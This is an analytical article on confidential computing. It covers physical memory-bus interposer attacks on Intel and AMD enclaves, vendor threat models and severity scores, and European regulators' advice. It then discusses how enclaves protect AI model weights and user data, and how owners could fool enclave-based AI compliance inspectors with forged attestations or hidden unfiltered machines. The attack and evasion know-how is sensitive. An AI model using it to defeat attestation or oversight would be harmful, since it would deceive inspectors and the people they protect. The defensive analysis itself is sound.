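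Neither company sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from these statements and from Intel's engineering papers, it runs roughly like this:

1. An attacker needs access to the machine to attach an interposer.
2. Data centres control who gets that access.
3. Protecting a large memory against someone who does get access costs too much speed and capacity.
4. Physical attacks are therefore out of scope, and the chip maker does not have to fix them.

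The first premise is true, but the attacker needs very little access. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that their DDRop board takes only minutes to install. An attacker who wants to steal an attestation key does not even need the hospital's machine and can take the key from a different one.

The third premise also holds for complete protection, since a tree of tags over a whole server's memory is large and slow, which explains why Intel removed it from its server chips. But the premise doesn't apply to lighter, partial measures, such as having Intel's quoting enclave mix fresh random data into the secrets it writes to memory, so it doesn't justify doing nothing to protect the most valuable key on the machine.

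AMD sometimes repairs weaknesses that an attacker exploits by handling the hardware, even when it considers them outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way to run an attacker's code on the security processor. The attack requires physical access, and AMD calls it outside the SEV-SNP threat model, yet AMD released updates for four series of server processors as an additional layer of defence. BadRAM, which also involves tampering with hardware, received a CVE number too, and *Security Center*, a list of advisories from the server maker MiTAC Computing, refers customers to BIOS versions with the fix. The weaknesses AMD leaves alone are mostly those that firmware cannot repair. "Out of scope" accurately describes AMD's specification, but whether a fix exists seems to matter more in AMD's decisions to act.

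### Who controls access to the machine

The second premise, that data centres control access, is the most problematic. In cloud computing, the data centre normally belongs to the operator or to a landlord the operator has chosen. The opposing argument is that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the operator, and the operator controls access to the machine, so a threat model without physical access leaves out the operator.

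Companies sell confidential computing as protection against the cloud operator. T-Systems' *Secure data in use with confidential computing* tells public authorities that they need "operator exclusion", meaning that cloud operators cannot view sensitive data, and that confidential computing guarantees it. IT-Administrator's *IONOS verschlüsselt Cloud-VMs auch im Betrieb* reports the German provider IONOS's claim that it can neither see nor alter the virtual-machine image a customer supplies. It also repeats AMD's claim that SEV-SNP protects against replay, the return of old data to memory, without mentioning that this is true for a hostile hypervisor but not for a circuit on the memory bus. Independent experts use similar language. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what it computes, though he goes on to describe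 TEE.fail.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes HD Moore, a security researcher with more than thirty years' experience, who was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access from their threat models "when it's the entire point". The article also counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about enclaves were confusing, misleading or false.

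Excluding physical attacks is hard to reconcile with the rest of Intel's and AMD's threat models, which treat the operator's hypervisor, boot firmware and administrators as hostile. An organisation willing to tamper with all its software to read a customer's data would probably also be willing to open the case. The chip makers did publish the exclusion before the attacks appeared, though, and their products aren't defective just because customers oversell them in advertisements.

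The operator's management need not be dishonest for someone to get to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three other routes:

- Technicians, system administrators and contractors who can open the server racks may act on their own.
- Somebody may plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module while the server is in transit or while staff are setting it up. The operator may then vouch for the machine in good faith. A thief can also extract an attestation key before a used server changes hands.
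- The authorities may compel the operator to give them access.

For the last of these, Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* names two American laws, the CLOUD Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies compel providers to hand over communications. A provider that cannot decrypt a customer's memory can answer such a demand only with ciphertext. That answer is weaker now that anyone can download the plans for DDRop. The technical results don't settle whether a court could order a company to build and install one. Techzine also argues that a 2024 American law extends these duties to chip makers such as Intel and AMD. If Techzine's reading is correct, the problem goes beyond interposers, because every customer has to trust the chip maker.

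### A guarded hall, a small host and a machine of one's own

How much the exclusion matters depends on who has the machine.

Large cloud providers protect customers with guards and locks, and also by dividing work among employees. An attacker using DDRop needs both control of the host's software and physical access to the server. The technicians who replace memory modules usually can't administer the hypervisor, and the engineers who administer it may never enter the data hall. A dishonest employee would therefore probably fail without an accomplice. Combining enclaves with ordinary security provides this protection, since without the enclave the hypervisor engineer could read the patient records alone.

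The company as a whole has both kinds of access, because its management can instruct both the engineer and the technician, and so can a court that has authority over the management. Once the argument relies on guards, who work for the provider, "the provider cannot read it" becomes "the provider's staff cannot easily read it". That weaker protection is still worth paying for, but it covers employees who break the company's rules and gives no assurance about what the company itself might decide to do.

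Suppose the developer instead rents from a small GPU host that keeps thirty servers in rented space in another company's data centre. The host employs three people, and each can both log in to the hypervisor and replace a memory module, so any of them could carry out an attack that requires both without an accomplice. The landlord's staff and other tenants' contractors may walk past the same racks, and the host may have bought some of its servers second-hand. The quote is identical to one from the large cloud, because it contains no information about physical security or staff roles. Even the weaker statement about staff now depends on the honesty of three people whom the developer may never have met. The enclave still stops an intruder who breaks into the hypervisor over the internet but cannot reach the rack, and for many customers that intruder is the more likely threat.

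When the attacker owns the machine, the second premise is false. The owner has unlimited time, can slow down the memory bus without anyone noticing, and can ruin several processors while practising. Leaving physical attacks out of scope then excludes the only attacker present. Networks that let anyone join with their own hardware are in this position, and WireTap demonstrated the consequence on one of them by forging entry to Secret Network's test network.

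An attacker who extracts a key from a machine in a garage can use it to mislead clients of a guarded data center, unless the clients' software accepts only the provider's machines. Intel's advice to identify platform certificates addresses this risk. Meta told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's system has protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

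Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 distinct attacks on TEEs since 2017 but concludes that the technology still lowers the risk for most deployments, since somebody who could once read a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor now needs a side channel, an interposer or a compromise of the trust root. This is convincing for a hospital whose records are already on a rented server. It is much less convincing for a hospital that moves its records from its own machines to the cloud because it has heard that the provider cannot read them, since that hospital should compare the risk with keeping the records in its own locked server room.

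### What the severity scores measure

The exclusion also affects how the flaws appear in public databases, which rate severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The table below gives the scores that Sardar and colleagues compare across confidential computing in the August version of their draft, with DDRop added. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* quotes AMD as saying in September 2026 that it would neither assign DDRop a CVE nor release mitigations for it.

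| Flaw | What the attacker needs | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | An interposer | No CVE |
| TEE.fail | An interposer | No CVE |
| DDRop | An interposer and control of the host | No CVE from AMD |
| TDXdown | Control of the host | 2.5 |
| Staleus | Control of the host | 4.0 |
| BreakFAST | Control of the host | 4.2 and 5.9 (two CVEs) |
| BadRAM | An altered memory module | 5.3 |
| Fabricked | Control of the host and its boot firmware | 5.9 |
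| Attested TLS relay | A position in the network and the server's signing key | 7.5 |

Sardar and colleagues, who found the flaw with the highest score, infer from the scores that attested TLS is less mature than the rest of the technology and one of its weakest links. The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They list the severity of WireTap and TEE.fail as "None", but the vendors declined to register these attacks, and nobody assessed them as harmless. The effects of TEE.fail are at least as serious as those of the relay, because a stolen attestation key lets an attacker forge quotes for any connection.

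Scope also influences the numbers through the scoring formula. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw scores 7.5 if it lets an attacker read all the data but not change them, and anyone can easily exploit it over a network without an account. If the same flaw requires physical access and nothing else changes, the score falls to 4.6. The deduction makes sense for an office computer, since few attackers can get to it. It makes less sense for a hospital that fears its server company, because that company already has physical access to the machines.

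The clearest comparison is between Fabricked and DDRop, two attacks in which writes that should protect a virtual machine never reach memory. Fabricked uses software, which is in scope, so it has a CVE number, a severity score and a firmware update. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also lists the minimum version that relying parties should look for in the attestation evidence, which is 5 for the SEV-SNP firmware on the EPYC 9005 series. DDRop has none of these because it uses a physical interposer, which is out of scope.

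A company that tracks its risks by CVE number therefore misses the attacks that no update can fix. Its dashboard may show every known flaw as repaired on a server whose attestation key someone extracted last month. The scores remain useful for deciding which update to install first, but they are a poor guide to which part of confidential computing is weakest.

### What the French and German authorities advise

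The French agency ANSSI dated its position paper 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail. The paper sorts attackers into four classes: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, a physical attacker, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Its example of a malicious administrator is a rogue employee, and its example of a physical attacker is a malicious cloud provider. Under this classification, vendors who exclude physical attacks from their threat model exclude the cloud provider itself but not its rogue employees.

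The agency notes that sellers often promise the same confidentiality and integrity as a machine on the customer's premises, which would have to include resistance to physical attack. It advises customers worried about targeted attacks by the provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own physically protected hardware.

ANSSI has other reasons for its judgement besides the dispute about physical attacks. It considers confidential computing too weak against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks, because researchers have repeatedly broken the protections with software attacks and because customers of current cloud offerings cannot verify everything that runs in their virtual machines. No one has yet evaluated these platforms under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and no evaluation profile for secure remote execution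 existed when ANSSI wrote. The agency also finds that confidential computing alone does not satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its certification framework for cloud providers, which covers protection from non-European law.

Even so, ANSSI recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, since they make several kinds of attack harder. Contrary to the usual sales pitch, it recommends them as an extra layer at a provider the customer already trusts and advises against relying on them at one the customer doesn't.

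Carina Hilt, deputy press spokesperson of Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". She also said that it does not remove a customer's dependence on other services such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues quote this as confirmation of the attested TLS flaw, but her remark does not mention the protocol and would be just as true if the protocol had no flaws.

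The BSI has further demands for the separate European cloud it is working on with Amazon. According to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026), it asks for technical barriers that keep user data from leaving the EU and prevent anyone outside from controlling the system or switching it off, including through updates. It also asks for separate operating staff made up only of EU citizens, which would be hard to explain if the BSI thought hardware could make it irrelevant who runs the system. But the BSI does not dismiss confidential computing. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* reports that the 2026 edition of C5, the BSI's catalogue of criteria for cloud providers, adds controls on the technology and becomes mandatory on 1 June 2027.

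DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a joint resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, which are independent of the BSI, treats the absence of physical attacks as an assumption that providers must state openly. The authorities point out that the technology was developed to separate customers who share a machine. Keeping data secret from the operator requires a much stronger attacker model, because the operator can handle and manipulate the hardware. The technology can add a great deal of security if the assumption holds, but it does not have the promised effect if the assumption fails, for instance because the operator has to give a third party access to the hardware. The authorities still recommend it as valuable protection against other customers and individual insiders, and relying on a guarded data center justifies little more than that.

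Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a more favourable view. Its brief *Confidential computing* (2025) says that the cloud provider cannot access the data or interfere with the processing, provided the hardware works as promised, and recommends the technology for security-critical applications where it is affordable. It regards side channels as the most relevant threat and does not discuss physical attacks. The brief was published in May 2025, before WireTap but five months after BadRAM became public. The NCSC also concludes that a provider without access is not responsible if someone compromises the data. Chip makers, in turn, treat physical attacks as a matter for the building's security, so the hospital would have nobody to hold responsible for an interposer.

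### AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips

In November 2026, AMD announced processors whose threat model includes some physical attacks. The Versal TR parts are adaptive systems-on-chip, which combine processor cores with logic that the customer can rewire, and AMD aims them at defence, data-centre networking, finance and critical industry. TechRadar explains that they protect against attacks through the back of the silicon, which is bare and faces up in most fast chips because they sit face down in their package. Near-infrared light passes through silicon. Once attackers have taken off the lid and made the chip thinner, they can therefore observe its transistors at work from behind or use a laser to interfere with them, and the protective mesh on the front stays intact.

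AMD covers the back of the chip with a second chip full of sensors, which detects physical attacks and stops the device from starting if somebody tampers with the cover or removes it. AMD also mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two chips. It has not explained this binding, which presumably prevents an attacker from substituting another cover. Improved sensors detect sudden changes in the supply voltage, which researchers at TU Berlin caused deliberately in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor in EPYC server chips.

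The announcement shows that a chip maker can treat the holder of a device as an attacker when customers will pay for it. Excluding physical attacks from the threat model for server processors is therefore a product and pricing decision that AMD could change. Customers who need such protection today often build it themselves from enclosures and extra components, so a finished part may well be cheaper for them. Nobody outside AMD can test the claims yet, because samples are not due until the second half of 2027. AMD also warns that the part is tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, and protects only against specified methods of attack.

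The announcement changes nothing for the hospital's server at present, and TechRadar notes that the threat model for EPYC has not changed. Fitting the same cover to an EPYC processor would not stop TEE.fail or DDRop, because their interposers work outside the package and the attacker never touches the silicon that the sensors guard. The cover might help against someone who opens the package to extract keys, but AMD probably could not just copy the design, because the cover would sit where a server processor sheds most of its heat. To include memory interposers in the threat model, AMD would have to change how the processor protects data outside the package, or move the memory inside it.

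## Relying on enclaves to protect model weights and user data

The developer of the medical model and the hospital rely on the same enclave, but a successful attack on it harms them in different ways. The developer has one secret file of weights, copied to every server that runs the model, while the hospital has thousands of smaller secrets, each in the enclave only while the model is working on it.

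### How each asset is lost

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). The file is then 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about two hours and thirteen minutes. A thief who starts at midnight has the whole model by a quarter past two.

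*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, allows developers to keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the enclave. Anyone who copies the encrypted file then needs only the key, typically 32 bytes long, to decrypt the weights. The study warns that thieves may take the file now and wait years for a key to leak.

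If a key is wrongly released even once, the developer permanently loses control of the model. The developer can train a new model, but the thief can keep using the old one. Because all the servers have the same weights, the thief can target the least protected server.

An attacker who takes over a machine gets user data session by session. If the service stores no user data, the attacker can read only what arrives after the takeover. The harm depends on how much traffic reaches that machine and whether the attacker can choose whose traffic it is.

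Suppose a service has 1,000 machines, one of them compromised, and sends each request to a machine at random. The attacker then sees 0.1 per cent of all requests. Somebody who sends ten requests a day makes 3,650 in a year, and the chance that at least one of them reaches the compromised machine is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

Nearly every regular user has a request exposed at some point, but the average is only three or four a year. An attacker who can steer traffic can use the same machine to read everything one chosen person sends.

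The table applies this to five attackers. It assumes that the firmware is up to date and that the operator, the company running the servers, is not the developer.

| Attacker | Weights: what enclaves add | Weights: what must come from elsewhere | User data: what enclaves add | User data: what must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Control of the host no longer exposes the weights | An inference program with few bugs, a well-guarded key broker, output limits | Control of the host no longer exposes prompts | An inference program with few bugs that stores no prompts |
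| Malicious administrator | An altered program gets no key | A key policy that no single person can change | An altered program fails attestation | A public log of approved programs |
| Technician with hardware access | A stolen memory module contains only ciphertext | Guards, sealed cases, separate staff for hardware and software | The same | The same, and routing that hides whose data is where |
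| Operator itself | Theft takes a physical attack or an unpublished flaw | An operator the developer trusts, or the developer's own site | Spying takes a physical attack or an unpublished flaw | Relays and logs run by other companies, outside inspectors |
| State | Protection against remote hacking, but little against pressure on the operator or chip maker | Choice of country, guarded sites, vetted staff | The operator can answer a simple demand only with ciphertext | Choice of country, keeping the most sensitive data out of the cloud |

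Enclaves help most against the first two attackers. Against the last two, the developer and the hospital depend mainly on the measures in the "elsewhere" columns.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple owned all the original servers and built them around its own chips, so users need protection from Apple itself. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access who can defeat some hardware protections and perhaps extract data during processing. Intel and AMD exclude such attackers from the threat models for their server processors.

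Apple's first defence is to inspect the hardware. During manufacture, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using independent records, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's security processor. A user's device sends data only to servers with valid certificates.

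The second defence, which Apple calls target diffusion, keeps an attacker who manages to compromise part of the system from aiming the attack at a particular person. The user's device leaves personal identifiers out of the request's routing information. To prove that it may use the service, the device presents a single-use credential based on blind signatures, in which the signer does not see what it signs and so cannot recognize it later. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address. Apple's load balancer, the program that distributes requests, then picks a small group of servers without information that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer traffic by network address.

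Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that nobody had applied this idea to machine learning before, and that it also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data. Even if nobody can fix the leak, it does less damage when attackers can't choose whose data they get.

The system depends most heavily on trust in Apple, which designs the chips, signs the software, certifies the servers and runs the building. Researchers can inspect the published software, which Apple promises to release within 90 days of logging it, but they can't inspect the silicon of every server in the same way. Users also have to trust the relay company not to cooperate with Apple. The system requires fairly little extra trust from somebody who already keeps private messages on an iPhone, because the phone relies on the same company and much of the same hardware design.

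Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version of the service that runs in Google's data centres on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple writes that it does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. It also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and opens them to the same public inspection as its own programs. Confidential computing usually leaves the host out of that base, but including it makes sense because attacks such as Fabricked and DDRop need a hostile host, which is harder to run if the host must prove what software it booted.

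Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so a stolen Intel attestation key should not be enough to impersonate a server. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it holds the keys used to receive user data in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input.

Google still has custody of the servers, and two signatures don't stop someone from reading a memory bus, so this version depends on Google's guards and staff to keep interposers out. Apple announced that it would phase in the protections over a summer preview period, so some of what it described was still planned.

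### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users can have an AI model summarize unread messages or suggest replies without Meta seeing the text. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the company has since extended it to private conversations with its AI. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes servers with AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Meta's own data centres.

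The routing resembles Apple's. The app uses an anonymous credential, and a relay run by Fastly, a network company, hides the user's IP address while Meta's load balancer chooses a server. For some features, the app then connects to that server directly, and Meta may see the address. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection from a pool with a minimum size, and on strict limits on retries. Without these limits, Meta could drop one user's connections until the app chose a compromised server.

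The servers keep no record of earlier requests, which protects past conversations from someone who breaks in later. But the app therefore has to send the conversation so far with every request, so a single request that reaches a compromised server can reveal a whole conversation. Even the three or four exposed requests in the example above could disclose a good deal.

Meta records its software in a log kept by the network company Cloudflare, and the app refuses servers whose software isn't in it. The log lacks the tree of hashes that would let outsiders detect a rewritten entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to change it. Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. The log also contains the identities of authorised servers, which should let the app reject a quote signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere.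 That is probably what Meta meant when it said that a TEE.fail attacker could not impersonate its servers.

Meta acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its links to other GPUs. Meta relies instead on the chip's packaging, the speed of the connections and, for the links, the lack of commercial equipment that can tap them. The lack of commercial equipment is weak protection, because an attacker can build their own. DDRop built a memory interposer from $159 worth of parts. Links between GPUs are faster and probably harder to tap, but Meta would have far more money to spend on it than a university laboratory.

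Users must above all trust Meta not to physically attack its own servers, because it owns them and employs the people who guard them. Researchers also still criticize how Meta binds its attestation evidence to the connection. Users get substantial protection against a curious employee and less against a decision by Meta's management, although Meta would need a physical attack or an undisclosed flaw to read messages without leaving a public trace in the log.

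Meta says it will consider switching the service off if a flaw weakens the service's guarantees and no fix is available. AMD plans no fix for DDRop, but whether that flaw weakens the guarantees depends on whether Meta counts itself as a possible attacker.

### Weights on the customer's premises

Some hospitals would rather run the model in their own building. Patient records then stay with the hospital, but the developer's weights are on a machine the hospital owns, so the developer has to worry about a customer with unlimited physical access.

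NVIDIA has published a reference design for this case. It uses Confidential Containers, open-source software that puts each group of containers in its own small confidential virtual machine. Staff can keep using Kubernetes without rewriting their applications. The virtual machine gets the key to the weights from a key broker in the usual way. Its operating system contains little beyond what the model needs, which leaves an intruder fewer programs to attack.

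NVIDIA lists risks that the design does not cover, including application bugs, an owner who shuts the machine down, and insecure networks and storage. It does not list physical attacks, even though the developer wants protection from the owner of the building. An allow-list of machines doesn't help because the customer's machine has to be on it. The customer could use a DDRop interposer to forge the approved program's measurement and get the key.

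This design therefore works only if the customer is unwilling or unable to attack the hardware. That is reasonable to assume of a hospital, which has no use for a stolen model and would risk its contract and reputation by taking one, but not of a competitor or a company controlled by a state that wants the model. The design is suitable only for weights whose theft the developer could tolerate.

### What AI laboratories have proposed for weights

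OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for GPUs that can attest to their authenticity, so that weights could remain encrypted until they reach the chip. The most detailed later proposal is Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which splits the server that runs the model into two parts. Anthropic treats the larger part, which handles requests and is often updated, as untrusted. The smaller part, the loader, runs on a separate virtual machine. It decrypts the weights and the user's text and passes them to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model). The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. If the loader works properly, an intruder in the larger part cannot get the weights.

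However, the features for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an accelerator were not yet well established when Anthropic wrote, so it said it would rely for now on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This design mostly depends on trusting those providers, and it mainly protects Anthropic from intruders in its own systems. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict what features might follow.

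Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider three ways to keep the key that decrypts the weights. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights and get permission to decrypt them by making a small change to the access policy. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely, protect its connection to the cloud and check attestation evidence correctly. The third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. This is difficult if the enclave has no permanent storage, because the key disappears when the machine stops.

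The study links the third option to a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. The top two are for models dangerous enough that leading cyber powers might try to steal them. RAND recommends confidential computing for these levels, with keys that stay inside the enclave, audited code and protection against physical attacks. Current servers do not meet the last requirement on their own, so a developer aiming for these levels also needs guarded buildings.

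Other labs focus on user data. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, which is meant to hide prompts and answers from the cloud provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel Trust Authority checks the attestation evidence. On an Intel machine, the user therefore relies on Intel both to certify the processor and to check its evidence.

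*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts with about 70 per cent confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027. It argues that these would also protect weights, because a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. This is true of the private cloud's servers, but the developer usually has an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat these protections, and suggest destroying the unencrypted copies or training inside an enclave.

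### Further measures and what each one buys

Guarded sites protect model weights and user data from outsiders and from technicians acting alone, but not from the operator. An allow-list of machines does more to protect weights than user data, because an attacker with a machine outside the site needs only one key release to get the weights. To read user data, the attacker would have to keep diverting users' connections.

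Relying parties enforce patches by setting a minimum firmware version and refusing machines that run an older one. Meta's app has a minimum built in and sends it with each request. When the server checks the other enclaves that will handle the data, it applies the stricter of the app's minimum and its own, so if one minimum is out of date, the other can still exclude unpatched machines.

The same rule has to apply to the developer's own programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a thief starts a retired enclave program that has a known bug. The program's measurement is still genuine, so if the key broker still accepts it, the thief gets the key and uses the bug to extract the weights. The developer must therefore remove each retired program from the broker's policy. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature expires after 24 hours,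 so a server can't keep showing an old list that omits a newly withdrawn program.

Short-lived keys work well for user data. If each session has its own key and both sides delete it afterwards, a key stolen on Friday can't decrypt Thursday's conversation. Short-lived keys protect weights much less. The developer can encrypt the file under a new key every week, but a thief with last week's file and key can still decrypt the same model. Using different keys for different copies helps slightly, because the thief then needs the key that matches the stolen copy.

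Repeated attestation lets a relying party stop using a machine that has restarted with different software or fallen below the minimum version. Meta's servers produce a new report for each session. Meta also restarts them regularly, which removes an intruder who exists only in memory and whom the report would not reveal. The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program's behaviour, because an operator can change an unmeasured setting without breaking the attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that a Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's system found many of its weaknesses in this area. Repeated attestation also can't protect weights that the machine has already copied elsewhere.

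Routing that hides the user's identity doesn't protect model weights, since every server has the same ones. For user data, it may be the best available response to unpatchable flaws, because it works even when an attacker has completely broken one server. However, it adds a relay company that the user must trust, and it can't hide an identity revealed in the text, so it does little for a hospital that sends its letterhead with every record.

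Limiting a server's outgoing bandwidth makes model weights slow to steal, because the weights are so large. Anthropic mentions such limits as a possible addition to its loader. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each. That is 0.32 megabits per second, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not slow normal service. Copying a terabyte of weights would then take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

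The output limit has to cover all servers together. If each server had its own limit, an attacker who controlled 100 of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and have all of it in about 22 hours. The limit must also be enforced on equipment that the attacker doesn't control, so it works better against an intruder than against the operator, who owns the network and can remove a disk. Any useful limit would still let a 32-byte decryption key out almost instantly. Limiting output therefore protects the weights only if the encrypted file is also hard to obtain, which is a reason to store it securely.

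### The performance overhead

NVIDIA tested its confidential mode on recent B300 GPUs in servers with Intel TDX. The test ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters at 8 bits each, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA describes performance as nearly identical, at "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed. The measured throughput was 1.0 to 7.5 per cent lower with protection on.

| Length of prompt and answer, in tokens | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss of throughput |
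|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0% (4 requests at once) | 7.5% (128 requests at once) |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0% (32 requests at once) | 3.6% (256 requests at once) |

At the largest loss, a company would need about 1,081 GPUs to do the work of 1,000. The overhead comes mainly from encrypting each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU, so it is larger for many small pieces than for a few large ones. Slower encrypted transfers may also slow a service that moves a lot of data to the GPU.

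NVIDIA took these measurements on its own hardware, using one model and software that its engineers had helped tune for confidential mode. NVIDIA says its table covers the delay before the first token of an answer, but the published table has no figures for that delay, which chat users notice more than a small loss of throughput.

The measurements also leave out overhead from the design of a private service. Services normally save a language model's intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. Meta discards these results after each request, so its servers have to reprocess the earlier conversation every time the user sends a message. For long conversations, this could easily add more overhead than the encryption.

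### Enclaves for checking compliance with AI rules

Some researchers want to use enclaves to verify that companies or states obey rules about AI. An inspector could request attestations that a data centre's machines run only approved models, apply the required safety filters and keep a tamper-evident log of their work. The inspector would not have to read users' conversations. Gloria Z argues that this could allow oversight without giving up privacy, and that companies already have commercial reasons to build most of the technology it needs.

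Here, as in NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the adversary is the machine's owner. But cheating an inspector is easier than stealing a secret from the enclave, because the owner only needs a false report. A stolen attestation key or a forged measurement is enough to produce one, and a state can pay for both. Gloria Z considers physical attacks on the memory bus relatively easy in this setting.

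Attestation reports can be accurate and still leave out machines. A server that attests to an approved program could also run a second virtual machine with a different model and no filters, and neither machine's report would show that the other exists. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner diverted 1 per cent of this capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Inspectors would need other evidence to detect this, such as power consumption, network traffic and the results of surprise requests to repeat a recorded computation.

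The inspector also has to trust the chip makers, who could certify false evidence. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and another country is unlikely to rely on them alone to verify an American laboratory's compliance. Gloria Z considers most of the security problems fixable, but sees the reliance on vendors as the root of trust as one of the hardest that remain, and recommends open chip designs that all parties can inspect. Open designs would help against hidden back doors, but inspectors would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, and the owner could still attach an interposer to a correctly built chip.
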